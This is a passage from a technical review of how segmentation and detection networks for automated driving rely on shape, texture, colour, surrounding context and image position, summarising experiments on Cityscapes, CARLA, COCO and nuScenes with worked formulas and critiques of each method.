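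The mosaics also disrupt the position, size and surroundings of objects. Sky can lie below road, and fragments of pedestrians can fill a cell as large as a bus. Diffused images keep the ordinary layout, so comparing the two image types tests texture against shape combined with these other cues. This probably favours the network trained on shape.

### What networks learn from each cue

Mütze and colleagues trained a separate network on each version of the Cityscapes street images and tested every network on ordinary Cityscapes images. They used 2,975 training images, 500 test images and 19 classes. The networks were either DeepLabV3, a CNN for segmentation, or SegFormer, a transformer, which uses attention to relate distant parts of an image. Each network started from random weights, so ImageNet pretraining could not influence which cues it relied on. The table gives mIoU in per cent.

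| Cues available in training | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| All except hue and saturation (grey images) | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Shape and colour (diffused images) | 42.2 | 50.5 |
| Shape and brightness (grey diffused images) | 27.9 | 39.0 |
| Texture and colour (mosaics) | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| Shape alone (contour maps) | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Colour of a single pixel | 11.3 | – |

Untrained networks with random weights scored about 0.3%, so even the colour of one pixel carries some information about its class. Hue and saturation add almost nothing when shape, texture and brightness are all present.

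Mütze and colleagues conclude that neither shape nor texture clearly dominates. The gap between the diffused images and the mosaics is 22 points, but its size depends on which part of colour accompanies the cue. When they kept hue and saturation but removed brightness, the CNN scored 19.5% from shape and 20.6% from texture.

The transformer and the CNN scored almost the same with all cues present, but the transformer learned more from most of the reduced sets of cues. It did slightly worse than the CNN with the contour maps and with photographs that had lost only their brightness (58.8% against 59.9% for the photographs). The cues ranked in nearly the same order for both models.

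All these scores measure what a network can learn from given cues when it has no others. A network trained on ordinary images might still ignore those cues. Mütze and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Mazurowski, who used datasets with few images and classes and found that CNNs favoured other cues over shape when several were available.

### Domain shift in the ranking

A network trained on contour maps has learned only from line images, which differ from ordinary photographs in almost every respect. Its 13.4% on photographs may therefore reflect domain shift more than any weakness of shape as a cue. Mütze and colleagues checked this by altering the test images in the same way as the training images.

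| CNN trained on | mIoU on ordinary images | mIoU on images altered as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Contour maps | 13.4 | 55.8 |
| Diffused colour images | 42.2 | 48.5 |
| Diffused grey images | 27.9 | 45.0 |

Contours alone support better segmentation than diffused shape and colour together, and the CNN trained on contours scores within ten points of the one trained on ordinary images. The transformer's score changes just as much, from 11.3% to 54.8%. Adding colour to diffused shape raises the score by 14 points on ordinary images but only 3.5 on diffused ones, which suggests that colour mainly helped the network cope with the move to unfamiliar images.

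The edge detector that produces the contour maps is a trained network that has learned from other images which edges tend to define objects, so the maps are not a neutral measure of shape. Some of the 55.8% may come from this earlier training. Diffusion also has a disadvantage, because it can erase a faint border that the edge detector would have drawn.

There is no matching figure for texture, because building a mosaic requires the labels of the regions it comes from, and test images are unlabelled. The texture network is trained on random polygons and tested on real streets, so its 20.1% reflects the performance lost in that change. Shape therefore ranks above texture on Cityscapes for networks trained on altered images and tested on ordinary ones, but this ranking does not establish which cue carries more information about the classes.

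### Large surfaces, borders and the simulator

The CNN trained on diffused colour images extracted useful information about most of the 19 classes. The CNN trained on mosaics did so mainly for classes that cover large areas, such as road, buildings and vegetation. The mosaic-trained CNN labelled 72% of Cityscapes pixels correctly but reached an mIoU of only 20%, because a few large classes account for most of the pixels while mIoU weights every class equally.

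Mütze and colleagues also compared accuracy near the borders between classes with accuracy farther from them. They counted a pixel as border if another class lay within four pixels of it. The table gives the percentage of pixels that each CNN labelled correctly.

| Test images | Part of the region | Shape and colour | Texture and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Interior | 88.6 | 75.1 |
| Cityscapes | Border | 56.5 | 37.2 |
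| CARLA simulator | Interior | 82.6 | 89.8 |
| CARLA simulator | Border | 70.4 | 47.9 |

Shape cues give higher accuracy than texture cues at the borders in both datasets. Border pixels make up only about 7.5% of Cityscapes, as calculated from the interior, border and overall accuracies, but they matter much more for small objects. A distant pedestrian eight pixels wide is all border, so the texture network is weakest where missing a label could be most serious.

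The results for the two datasets differ inside the regions. Mütze and colleagues attribute this to the simulator, which covers its objects with a limited number of textures that each identify their class well. Real streets have relatively little texture, and their textures distinguish the classes less clearly. The team tested on simulated towns not used for training, but this is a weak test of texture reliance if the simulator draws the new towns with the same materials.

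The two cues complement each other in the simulator. A small additional network learned how to weight the shape and texture networks at each pixel. It generally gave more weight to shape near borders and to texture inside large regions. The combination reached 78.1% mIoU, about 19 points above the shape network and more than 22 above the texture network.

In Heinert and colleagues' 2024 experiments, a CNN trained on CARLA scored 78.0% there and 19.5% on Cityscapes. Training on diffused CARLA images, which have less texture, lowered the Cityscapes score further, to 10.6%. This suggests that texture was not the main problem, and that it apparently carried some information that was valid in both datasets. Heinert and colleagues point out that the datasets also differ in shape, because simulated objects have more angular outlines than real ones.

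### Tests on networks trained normally

Heinert and colleagues trained networks on unaltered Cityscapes images and tested them on diffused ones to find out what an ordinary network relies on. They used 14 classes that Cityscapes and CARLA share. Mild diffusion reduced the score of DeepLabV3+, a CNN, from 72.6% to 19.5% (27% of the original) and that of SegFormer, a transformer, from 63.5% to 39.3% (62%). Both networks started from random weights, so pre-training did not cause the difference.

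In the same paper, Heinert and colleagues made a rare comparison between classification and segmentation on the same streets. They cropped individual objects out of Cityscapes and trained a CNN to classify them. Its class-averaged accuracy fell from 86% on the original crops to 54% on diffused ones, so it kept 63% of its original accuracy. The segmentation CNN lost a far larger share of its score. The networks, class lists and scores differ, but the result does not support the idea that a segmentation network depends less on texture because it has to find outlines.

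In *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025), the Wuppertal researchers turned this approach into two scores for comparing trained networks. They measure Q_O, the mIoU on ordinary images, Q_S, the mIoU on diffused images, and Q_T, the mIoU on shuffled images. To shuffle an image, they divide it into Voronoi cells and fill each cell with a randomly chosen part of the same image, together with its labels. The shape bias is

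S_cd = (Q_S / s) / (Q_S / s + Q_T / t),

where s and t are the averages of Q_S and Q_T over all the networks in the comparison. The robustness score is

R_cd = (Q_S + Q_T) / (2 Q_O).

One version of DeepLabV3+ has a Q_O of 0.802, a Q_S of 0.179 and a Q_T of 0.346. Dividing Q_S and Q_T by their averages, 0.260 and 0.364, gives 0.69 and 0.95, so S_cd is 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.95), or 0.42. R_cd is 0.33. SETR, a transformer, has a Q_O of 0.787, a Q_S of 0.480 and a Q_T of 0.366, which give an S_cd of 0.65 and an R_cd of 0.54.

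Among 22 networks for Cityscapes, the eight transformers had shape-bias scores between 0.51 and 0.65, while the other 14, nearly all convolutional, scored between 0.35 and 0.49. This fits the 2024 result. It is also compatible with Mütze and colleagues' finding that the cues rank similarly for CNNs and transformers, because that finding concerns what each design could learn from a cue, not what it relied on after ordinary training.

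The threshold of 0.5 depends on which networks are compared, because dividing by s and t makes it the average of the chosen group. A network's score would change if the group contained more transformers. One version of SegFormer scored almost the same on diffused and shuffled images (0.392 and 0.400) but received a shape bias of 0.58, because most of the other networks did much worse on the diffused images. Kim and colleagues found that the classifier score can rise because a network has become worse at texture, and S_cd, which is also a ratio, has the same weakness.

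The shuffled images do not isolate texture either. Cityscapes images measure 2,048 by 1,024 pixels, so when they are divided into 32 cells, each cell has on average the area of a square 256 pixels wide, which is large enough to contain a whole traffic light or pedestrian. Heinert and colleagues observed that DeepLabV3+ recognised traffic lights and signs inside the cells. Q_T therefore measures how well a network performs on a shuffled scene that still has many intact objects, and a network that relies on local shape could do well on it.

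### Diffused and repainted training images

Training on diffused images makes a CNN nearly insensitive to texture. In the 2024 experiments, CNNs trained on mildly diffused Cityscapes scored 56.6% on diffused images and 57.9% on ordinary ones, so restoring the texture did not lower their score. However, they scored almost 15 points lower on ordinary images than CNNs trained normally.

Training on images with texture removed by diffusion reduced segmentation accuracy most for small objects. With a stronger diffusion setting, IoU on ordinary images fell from 82% to 56% for people and from 63% to 23% for traffic lights, but only from 97% to 93% for road. Heinert and colleagues found that performance suffered most where diffusion had made an object's border faint. In those cases the network had learned from images in which the object was hard to make out, so part of the loss comes from the processing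 rather than the absence of texture.

Most of this loss is avoidable. When 80% of the training images were ordinary and the rest were diffused to four degrees, the CNN scored 70.2% on ordinary images, only 2.4 points below normal training. On mildly diffused images it scored 54.5%, compared with 19.5% for the normally trained CNN. On the simulator, however, it scored 44.5%, four points below the normally trained CNN.

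Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness*, took the opposite route and replaced textures with misleading ones instead of removing them. A trained network converts the photograph c and a painting s into features f(c) and f(s). The method then gives the photograph's features the average μ and the spread σ of the painting's:

z = σ(f(s)) × [f(c) − μ(f(c))] / σ(f(c)) + μ(f(s))

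A second network turns z back into an image. If a feature has an average of 2 and a spread of 1 in the photograph, but an average of 5 and a spread of 3 in the painting, a value of 3 in the photograph becomes 3 × (3 − 2) / 1 + 5, or 8. The arrangement of high and low values stays the same, which largely preserves the outlines.

Hamscher and colleagues applied this either to the whole image or separately to Voronoi cells, each with its own painting. With cells, a single car could have two or three unrelated surfaces, and the abrupt changes between them did not match any border in the labels. Processing an image with 16 cells took about four seconds, but was needed only once, before training.

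Robustness is the average mIoU on test images with noise, blur, reduced contrast and other corruptions, divided by mIoU on ordinary images. The table compares versions of DeepLabV3+ on all 19 Cityscapes classes, with mIoU and robustness given as percentages.

| Training images | Shape bias | mIoU, ordinary images | mIoU, diffused images | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.48 | 74.4 | 19.9 | 27.1 |
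| Mildly diffused | 0.84 | 52.4 | 56.2 | Slightly higher |
| One painting per image | 0.77 | 59.9 | 32.9 | About the same |
| 16 cells, all repainted | 0.79 | 63.4 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| 16 cells, about half repainted | 0.66 | 71.1 | 28.5 | Closer to 53.9 than to 27.1 |

Repainting all 16 cells doubled the robustness score, which is performance on corrupted images divided by ordinary mIoU. Part of that increase came from an 11-point drop in ordinary mIoU. Multiplying each score by the corresponding ordinary mIoU shows that performance on corrupted images still rose, from about 20% to about 34%.

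The loss in IoU again varied by class. With all 16 cells repainted, IoU fell from 60% to 34% for motorcycles, from 83% to 57% for buses and from 71% to 53% for traffic lights. For people it fell from 82% to 73%, and for cars by only two points. An average loss of 11 points could therefore hide an unacceptable loss for one kind of road user. Hamscher and colleagues suggest that rare classes lost more because the network had few examples to learn from, and that repainting made motorcycles harder to tell from bicycles.

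For the CNN, repainting only half of the cells seems to be the better trade-off, with a loss of about three points. SegFormer's robustness also improved, from 32.5% to 57.8% with four cells per image, but extra cells made it worse. Its ordinary mIoU fell from 67.8% to 58.1%.

### Painting classes and unlearning colour

Kamann and Rother's Painting-by-Numbers (2020) is an earlier attempt to make surface appearance less reliable during training. According to Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei in *Just Drive*, the method blends a colour mask derived from the correct labels into the training images. This pushes the network towards relying on geometry and makes it more robust to common corruptions without extra training data.

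Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei tried to remove colour from what the network learns rather than from the images. They added a second output to a segmentation network and trained it to predict the original colours from the network's internal features. The target colours come from the pixels, so this output needs no manual labels. During training, the method reverses the correction signal from the second output before it reaches the shared part of the network. This pushes the shared part towards features that make colour harder to recover, while the main output is still trained for correct segmentation. Training starts briefly without the second output, because the two aims can otherwise prevent the network from converging.

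On validation images with manipulated colours, mIoU differed by up to 85.5% from its value on the original images. Unlearning improved the handling of such changes by up to 61%, and the resulting network consistently did better than the ordinary one on people and vehicles. Both figures are maximums, so the typical effect may be much smaller. Some of the DeepLabV3 networks started from ImageNet weights, and Stelling and Atapour-Abarghouei acknowledge that this makes the origin of the colour reliance uncertain.

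The two experiments altered colour at different stages, which may explain why one found an 85.5% change while Mütze and colleagues' CNN lost only one point without hue and saturation. Mütze and colleagues removed colour before training, so their network learned to segment scenes without it. A network trained on colour images may come to depend on colour even when brightness, shape and texture would have been enough. The one-point loss suggests that training on grey images can prevent colour reliance with little loss of performance, provided that another part of the vehicle's software can still distinguish a red traffic light from a green one.

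### Whether a higher shape score improves robustness

Across the 22 Cityscapes networks, those with a higher shape bias also tended to withstand corruption better. Heinert and colleagues measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation between S_cd and average robustness was 0.67 when they shuffled the images into 32 cells and 0.81 with 128 cells. R_cd, which they had designed to predict robustness, reached only 0.47 with 32 cells, slightly below the 0.50 for mIoU on ordinary images. For classifiers, R_cd had reached 0.95.

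The average combines very different results for different corruptions. With 128 cells, the correlation between S_cd and robustness was 0.89 for blur but −0.14 for a filter that removes coarse structure and leaves fine detail. Blur and the diffusion used in the shape test both remove fine detail, so a network that handles one well should also handle the other. Part of the overall correlation may therefore arise because the shape test resembles some of the corruptions, and that part would not help predict failures when coarse structure is removed.

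The training experiments are better evidence of cause because they change one network's training instead of comparing unrelated designs. Repainting each image in a single style raised the CNN's shape bias from 0.48 to 0.77 but barely changed its robustness. Repainting 16 cells raised the bias only slightly further, to 0.79, but doubled robustness. Diffusion produced the highest shape bias and the best results on diffused images, but only minor gains in robustness. A higher shape bias was evidently not enough to make this CNN robust. Hamscher and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which training on edge maps increased shape bias without making networks more robust.

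Variety in the training images is a more plausible cause. An image with 16 paintings exposes the network to many combinations of surfaces and sudden changes that it has to ignore, some of which may resemble noise or lost contrast. Diffusion smooths all surfaces in the same way, so it provides no such training. The results were similar for small disturbances designed to mislead the network. Hamscher and colleagues found that the diffusion-trained networks resisted these least, even less than the normally trained ones. The CNNs that resisted them best had trained on images with about a quarter or half of the cells repainted, and had a lower shape bias than CNNs trained on fully repainted images. Variety explains SegFormer's results less well, since SegFormer became most robust with one or four paintings per image and gained moderately from diffusion.

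## Reliance on surrounding objects and background

Context is what surrounds the object a network has to label, as distinct from the object's own texture, shape and colour. It is often regular in street data, where cars stand on roads, riders sit on bicycles and pedestrians wait at crossings. A network trained on such data can get many labels right partly by using this context.

### Three kinds of context

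Co-occurring objects are the other things in view, such as the bicycle under a rider. The background surface is whatever lies directly behind or beneath the object, such as paving or asphalt. The scene type is the kind of place, such as a shopping street or a motorway. These three cues tend to change together, so they are hard to separate in an experiment.

| Kind of context | How it helps with a distant or half-hidden pedestrian | How it misleads |
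|---|---|---|
| Co-occurring objects | A stroller suggests that the vague shape behind it is a person | The network misses a person who is alone, or reports one beside an abandoned stroller |
| Background surface | Paving around a head and shoulders suggests a pedestrian behind a parked car | The network misses a person in the carriageway, or labels a post on the pavement as a person |
| Scene type | A few upright pixels outside a school probably belong to a child | The network misses a driver who has left a broken-down car on a motorway, or reports people in an empty shopping street |

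In their review *Context in object detection*, Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues (2025) explain that the pixels in and around a very small object often don't contain enough information to identify it, so the wider image becomes more useful. They also warn that wide context alone can confuse a detector, since the same dog may appear in a park or a bedroom.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much weight context deserves. Suppose the odds that an image patch contains a pedestrian are 1 to 10 at a crossing and 1 to 10,000 on a motorway. A blurred shape that is 50 times as likely to appear when a pedestrian is present as when one is absent raises the odds to 5 to 1 at the crossing, but only to 1 to 200 on the motorway. A sharp view of a head, arms and legs might be a million times as likely, which gives odds of 100 to 1 even on the motorway. A detector with sensible priors would report the clear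 figure in both places. Context becomes a shortcut when the network gives it enough weight to override clear evidence or replace missing evidence.

### Removing cars from street images

In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested reliance on surrounding objects by deleting objects from photographs. They used ADE20K, a dataset of everyday indoor and outdoor scenes, and a segmentation CNN called UperNet. For each edit, they cut out one object along its labelled outline, widened by a few pixels. A second network then filled the hole with plausible background (inpainting). They removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, because the inpainting network struggled with larger holes.

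They then compared the segmentation of the rest of the image before and after the edit. Their measure for a class c and a removed object r is

AR(c, r) = (images in which removing r changes the IoU of c by at least α) / (images that contain both c and r),

where α is a fixed threshold. Removing cars affected road in 21% of cases and sidewalk in 22%. In one of their examples, the network labelled part of the road as sidewalk once the car had gone. AR counts changes in either direction, so an image in which the segmentation improved also raises the score. It also doesn't distinguish a change just over the threshold from a complete failure.

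Some of the dependencies Shetty and colleagues found are harmless. For example, removing a plant affected the segmentation of its pot in 50% of cases, often because an empty pot looks like a bin. But they consider the dependence of road and sidewalk segmentation on cars spurious and potentially catastrophic in a self-driving car.

The table gives IoU on unedited test images, split into those with cars and those without, for the ordinary network and for one trained partly on images with objects removed.

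| Test images | Road, ordinary training | Road, edited images added | Sidewalk, ordinary training | Sidewalk, edited images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cars (258) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Without cars (149) | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The ordinary network scores 18 points lower on road and 27 points lower on sidewalk in images without cars. However, these images show different places from the images with cars, and may include more unpaved lanes and narrow alleys, where the edge of the road is hard to find even for a person. A network that ignored cars completely could therefore show the same gap.

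The removal test avoids this problem by comparing each street with itself, so the street's difficulty can't explain a change in road segmentation after an edit. But AR does not measure how much IoU the network lost on average, so it can't be used to work out how many of the 18 points are due to the missing cars.

Training on edited images reduced the share of affected cases, even for whichever removed object had the most effect, to 9% for road and 14% for sidewalk. It also narrowed the gap on unedited photographs from 18 to 14 points for road and from 27 to 19 for sidewalk. This second result matters more because a network could do better on edited images just by adapting to traces of inpainting. The remaining gap may reflect harder images, an incomplete remedy or both.

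The benefit depended on which objects Shetty and colleagues removed during training. Removing random objects lowered mIoU over all classes from 0.377 to 0.320, because these were often large and difficult to paint over. The best version raised mIoU to 0.385 by mostly removing objects that the network already segmented easily and penalising it for still labelling the filled area as the removed object.

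In the same paper, an image classifier for computer mice relied heavily on context despite an average precision (AP) of 0.88 on ordinary images. In more than 90% of the test cases, it gave a higher score to the image with the mouse removed than to at least one image that kept the mouse but had another object removed.

### Riders, bicycles and strollers in Cityscapes

Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, developed a method for finding out which surroundings a segmentation network needs, and applied it to Cityscapes. They replace everything outside a chosen object with a flat colour. An optimisation procedure then looks for the smallest part of the context that restores the network's original confidence in the object's class. It minimises

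λ × (area of M) + mean of max(f(x) − f(x_M), 0) over the object's pixels.

Here M is a mask of the restored context, f(x) is the network's confidence on the original image, f(x_M) is its confidence when only the object and the context in M are visible, and λ sets the penalty for restoring more context. If the object is recognisable on its own, M can be empty.

The first test of the method used artificial images in which one digit always appeared with a particular background texture. More than 90% of the restored context fell in the half of the background that contained the texture, compared with about 50% for three gradient-based methods.

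The restored context on Cityscapes was recorded by class, and the table gives two of these classes as percentages of the total.

| True class and prediction | Bicycle | Building |
|---|---|---|
| Rider, labelled rider | 22 | 11 |
| Rider, labelled person | 10 | 24 |
| Person, labelled person | 3 | 22 |
| Person, labelled rider | 18 | 13 |

The network evidently uses bicycles to distinguish riders from pedestrians. This is mostly sensible, since a rider is by definition a person on a vehicle. The errors follow the same pattern, but this doesn't prove that bicycles caused them. For example, if a parked van hides the bicycle, there is less bicycle to restore, and the rider looks more like a pedestrian. The percentages show where the useful context was, but they don't measure how much the network relied on it. The analysis of errors left out regions smaller than 625 pixels, so it provides little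 evidence about distant pedestrians, for whom context may matter most.

One of Hoyer and colleagues' examples shows a pedestrian pushing a stroller. The network labelled the pedestrian's head, shoulders and arms as rider and the rest of the body as person. For the mislabelled part, the method highlighted the arms and the stroller's handles. Hoyer and colleagues suggest that the arm pose caused the error, possibly together with the resemblance between stroller and bicycle handles.

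### The stroller in CausalVAD

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, propose that a stroller can have the opposite effect and act as a cue for "pedestrian". They modified VAD, a driving system that converts camera images into a planned path by way of detected objects and map elements. In their causal diagram, an object's features S and its predicted class Y have a hidden common cause Z, such as the presence of a stroller. Ordinary training learns P(Y | S), which mixes the effect of the features with that of Z. Tang and colleagues want the network to learn

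P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_z P(Y | S, z) P(z),

where do(S) means setting the features by intervention. The sum weights each context z by how common it is overall, instead of by how often it accompanies those features.

Suppose an unclear figure has a 90% chance of being a pedestrian if a stroller is present and a 50% chance if not. Strollers appear in 60% of scenes with such figures but in only 10% of all scenes. The ordinary probability that the figure is a pedestrian uses the 60% rate and is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. The adjusted probability uses the 10% rate and is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 54%.

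Because the context Z is unlabelled, Tang and colleagues group the system's internal object features into ten clusters and use the cluster centres as stand-ins for contexts. The network learns to estimate a bias from these centres and subtract it from the class scores. This assumes that the effects of object and context are additive and that the clusters represent context. The second assumption is doubtful because the clusters come from features of the objects themselves. Tang and colleagues chose ten clusters because nuScenes has ten object classes, so one cluster might represent pedestrians rather than a context. They describe the method as an approximation, not a proof that the causal effect can be identified.

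In experiments on nuScenes, the average error of the planned path fell from 0.74 to 0.54 metres, the collision rate fell from 0.44% to 0.11%, and detection mAP rose from 27.4% to 30.5%. The system was also more robust to corruption of the vehicle's speed reading or of its internal features for other road users and the map. The stroller shortcut remains an assumption, because none of these experiments removed a stroller from beside a pedestrian, and the rise in mAP covers all classes and could come from the additional trainable parts. An object-removal test could check for the shortcut by separately deleting the stroller, to see whether the detector still finds the pedestrian, and the pedestrian, to see whether it still reports one.

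### Unusual neighbours

Evidence that detectors do worse when objects appear in unusual company comes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled object classes. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured how typical a pair of classes is by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −log p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the share of images that contain both classes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images contain a bus and 200 contain a traffic light. If the two were unrelated, about 20 images would contain both, and NPMI would be 0. If 60 images contain both, it is 0.39, and if only five do, it is −0.26. The scale runs from −1, for pairs that never occur together, to 1, for pairs that always do.

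Gairola and colleagues tested models on photographs of objects alongside things they usually appear with and things they rarely appear with. The models scored between 5.4 and 11.0 points lower on the unusual combinations. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not narrow it. Some of the gap may exist because photographs of unusual combinations are harder in other ways.

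The study also included 5,523 synthetic scenes, some with object combinations that never occur in the COCO training images. Pasting objects into training images where they were unlikely to appear narrowed the gap by up to 23 points on the synthetic scenes, but by at most 1.6 points on real photographs. The larger gain on synthetic scenes may partly reflect training on artificial images.

### ContextShift

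*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) starts with 4,952 COCO photographs and changes the relation between an object and its background. It tests five detectors: Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them; YOLO26M, which works in one pass; and the transformers Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE.

One group of manipulations kept the original background but rotated, resized or moved a single object, with inpainting to fill the gap it left. Another replaced the background with a solid colour, a smooth gradient or soft random noise. The last group placed the object on a photograph in which no objects had been detected, taken from Places365, a collection sorted into 365 scene types.

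They again used NPMI to measure compatibility, this time between an object class and a scene type. To calculate it, they ran a separate detector on about 1.8 million Places365 images and counted which objects appeared in which scenes. Pizza has an NPMI of 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden. They then showed each object on 30 backgrounds, ranging from very incompatible to very compatible.

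The table gives averages over the five detectors, with the range in brackets. The last column is AP as a percentage of its value on the original images.

| Manipulation | Change in missed objects (%) | AP retained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object rotated | +94 (62 to 147) | 57 |
| Object shrunk | +106 (41 to 168) | 81 |
| Object enlarged | −9 (−12 to −5) | 105 |
| Object moved | +16 (0 to 41) | 94 |
| Solid colour | +13 (−3 to 43) | 95 |
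| Smooth gradient | +20 (6 to 51) | 91 |
| Soft noise | +32 (11 to 67) | 82 |
| Natural background, one object per image | +162 (90 to 227) | 86 |

The percentages in the middle column are relative to the original number of misses. A detector that misses 5 objects in 100 would miss about 16 after an increase of 227%.

Zlotnikov and colleagues treat all of these as changes of context, but rotation and shrinking also change the object. A shrunken car has fewer pixels, and a car on its side is unfamiliar against any background. Moving the object is a cleaner test of reliance on context because it doesn't change the object's appearance, and it had a much smaller effect.

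When the detectors failed on natural backgrounds, they usually missed the object rather than misclassifying it. Total predictions fell by 31% to 44%, and false positives by 33% to 61%. False positives fell partly because the new backgrounds, by design, contained no detectable objects that could trigger a wrong box.

To test whether the detector had found the missed objects but with low confidence, Zlotnikov and colleagues looked for any box with a confidence of at least 0.01 and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the object. On the least compatible fifth of the backgrounds, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5%. Where a box remained, its confidence fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would therefore recover only some of the missed objects.

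The share of objects that the detectors gave a usable box fell by 9.9% on the most compatible fifth of backgrounds, compared with 3.6% on the middle fifth. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a familiar scene creates specific expectations about lighting, size and position, which a pasted object violates.

They found a similar pattern in 36,335 pairs of objects and scenes from unedited COCO photographs. AP was 23% to 35% lower in the least compatible fifth than in the middle fifth, and 6% to 14% lower in the most compatible fifth. The pattern therefore does not require editing, but the groups contain different photographs and may differ in ways other than compatibility. For example, very typical scenes might be more crowded.

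As a remedy, they retrained YOLO26M with about 11,000 manipulated images added to the COCO training set, producing eight versions, each with a different manipulation. On 990 ordinary test images, AP rose from 0.877 to between 0.888 and 0.904, and misses per image fell by 9% to 22%. AP and misses per image add up to exactly 1 for every version, so the two figures probably reflect a single improvement.

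Training on swapped backgrounds helped only slightly on new backgrounds, where the retrained version kept 38.5% of its AP and the ordinary version kept 34.6%. Both figures are far below the 93% that YOLO26M kept in the main test, so the two set-ups evidently differ. On the other four manipulations, the retraining improved performance by less than one point. Zlotnikov and colleagues report a gain of 11.3 points, but their average for the ordinary version includes swapped backgrounds, where that version did worst, and their average for the retrained version does not.

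### From COCO to the road

Tests on COCO photographs leave several questions about driving unanswered. People usually frame a photograph around a subject, while a vehicle camera has a fixed position and records many small, partly hidden people at the side of the road. The single-object background test averages results over 30 classes, which include zebra, couch and sink as well as person, car and bicycle. The compatibility measure is also too coarse, because it assigns one value to each combination of class and scene type. A pedestrian on the pavement therefore gets the same value as a pedestrian in the carriageway of the same street.

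Fewer tests use driving data. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) notes that few studies have tried to explain the precise relationship between context and accuracy. In *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) masked the background in the internal features of a detector trained on Cityscapes and measured how its performance changed. This tests reliance on the background as a whole, but it does not separate the effects of the road surface, nearby objects and the type of street.

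### Artefacts in edited images

A network may react to traces of editing instead of the change in context. Inpainting can leave a blurred patch or the shadow of a removed object. *CrimEdit* (2025), which presents an editing method, notes that basic inpainting models often put random objects in the area they fill.

A further problem with adding objects is that editing models have learned context from their own training data. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) reports that one such model may produce implausible results when used to place a truck on a pavement, and may turn a vehicle to follow the lane instead of the requested direction. The images are therefore likely to be worst in the unusual situations that matter most for a context test, which could make a detector look more dependent on context than it is.

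Shetty and colleagues argue that inpainting artefacts do not explain their result, because removing most objects had little effect on most classes. This rules out a general reaction to inpainting but not a local one. Cars are fairly large and stand on the road, so removing them leaves a large filled area right beside the surfaces in question. The improvement on real photographs without cars is stronger evidence that the network had relied on cars.

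Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated their background test with five levels of blending, from a raw cut-out to heavy smoothing, and found roughly the same relation between compatibility and performance. They also grouped the backgrounds by an arbitrary measure based on the spelling of the class and scene names. Averaged over these groups, misses still rose by 40% to 126%. Much of the increase therefore occurs with any change of background, whether from pasting, clutter or the loss of the original scene. The differences between results on compatible and incompatible backgrounds are better evidence of learned associations than the total increase in misses.

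*What Do They See?* (2026) describes Counter-nuScenes, a set of driving images in which a commercial image generator has removed one object at a time. The dataset uses realistic inpainting instead of blacking out or blurring because it keeps the edited image closer to what a network normally receives. A second pipeline uses different inpainting models. If a network's output changes in the same way with both pipelines, artifacts from one editor are less likely to be the cause.

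People can also check the edits. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), raters compared 100 edited driving frames from three removal methods with the originals. They judged whether the object and its visual effects were gone and whether the rest of the image was unchanged. The sample covered different camera views and object sizes, which matters because an editor may remove a distant cyclist well but handle a nearby van badly.

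Gairola and colleagues used automatic checks to reject synthetic scenes with missing or unintended objects. They then cut the typical and atypical groups to equal size, which left 45% of the generated scenes. They also ran user studies in which participants did not know which condition an image belonged to, and concluded that rendering faults did not explain the gaps.

The most direct control is a sham edit, which uses the same procedure but leaves the relevant context unchanged. For the stroller test, the tester could remove a similar-sized litter bin at the same distance from the pedestrian. For a pedestrian moved into the carriageway, the sham edit moves the same figure to another stretch of pavement. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the original figures, 88% after the sham edit and 70% after the real one. Editing alone accounts for 7 points of the 25-point loss, and the remaining 18 are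 the estimated effect of the road surface.

This calculation assumes that the figure blends equally well into paving and asphalt. Unedited video doesn't require this assumption. If a camera films the same street shortly before and after a parked car drives away, the tester can compare how the model segments the road in the two frames without inpainting, as long as the light and camera position stay the same.

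## Image position and apparent size as cues to distance

An object's position in the image is also a form of context, but it is geometrically related to the object's distance, which an automated vehicle must estimate. On a flat road, a distant pedestrian's feet appear higher in the image than a near pedestrian's, and the distant pedestrian looks smaller. A network that estimates distance from a single photograph can use either cue.

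A network needs cues like these to estimate distance because a single image does not determine it. A 1:20 model car two metres away can fill the same pixels as a real car at forty metres. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What the Averages Hide* that a near object photographed with a short focal length can look the same as a distant one photographed with a long focal length. A picture of a blank wall could show a wall one metre away or five. A network therefore has to assume something about the scene or the camera to produce a distance in metres.

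### The two formulas

Suppose a level camera sits at height h above flat ground, with a focal length f measured in pixels. The line of sight to the point where an object touches the road drops by h over the distance Z. Inside the camera, the same line drops by y pixels below the horizon over the length f. The two triangles have the same shape, so y / f = h / Z, and

Z = f h / y.

The same reasoning applies to an object of known height H that appears s pixels tall. Here s / f = H / Z, so

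Z = f H / s.

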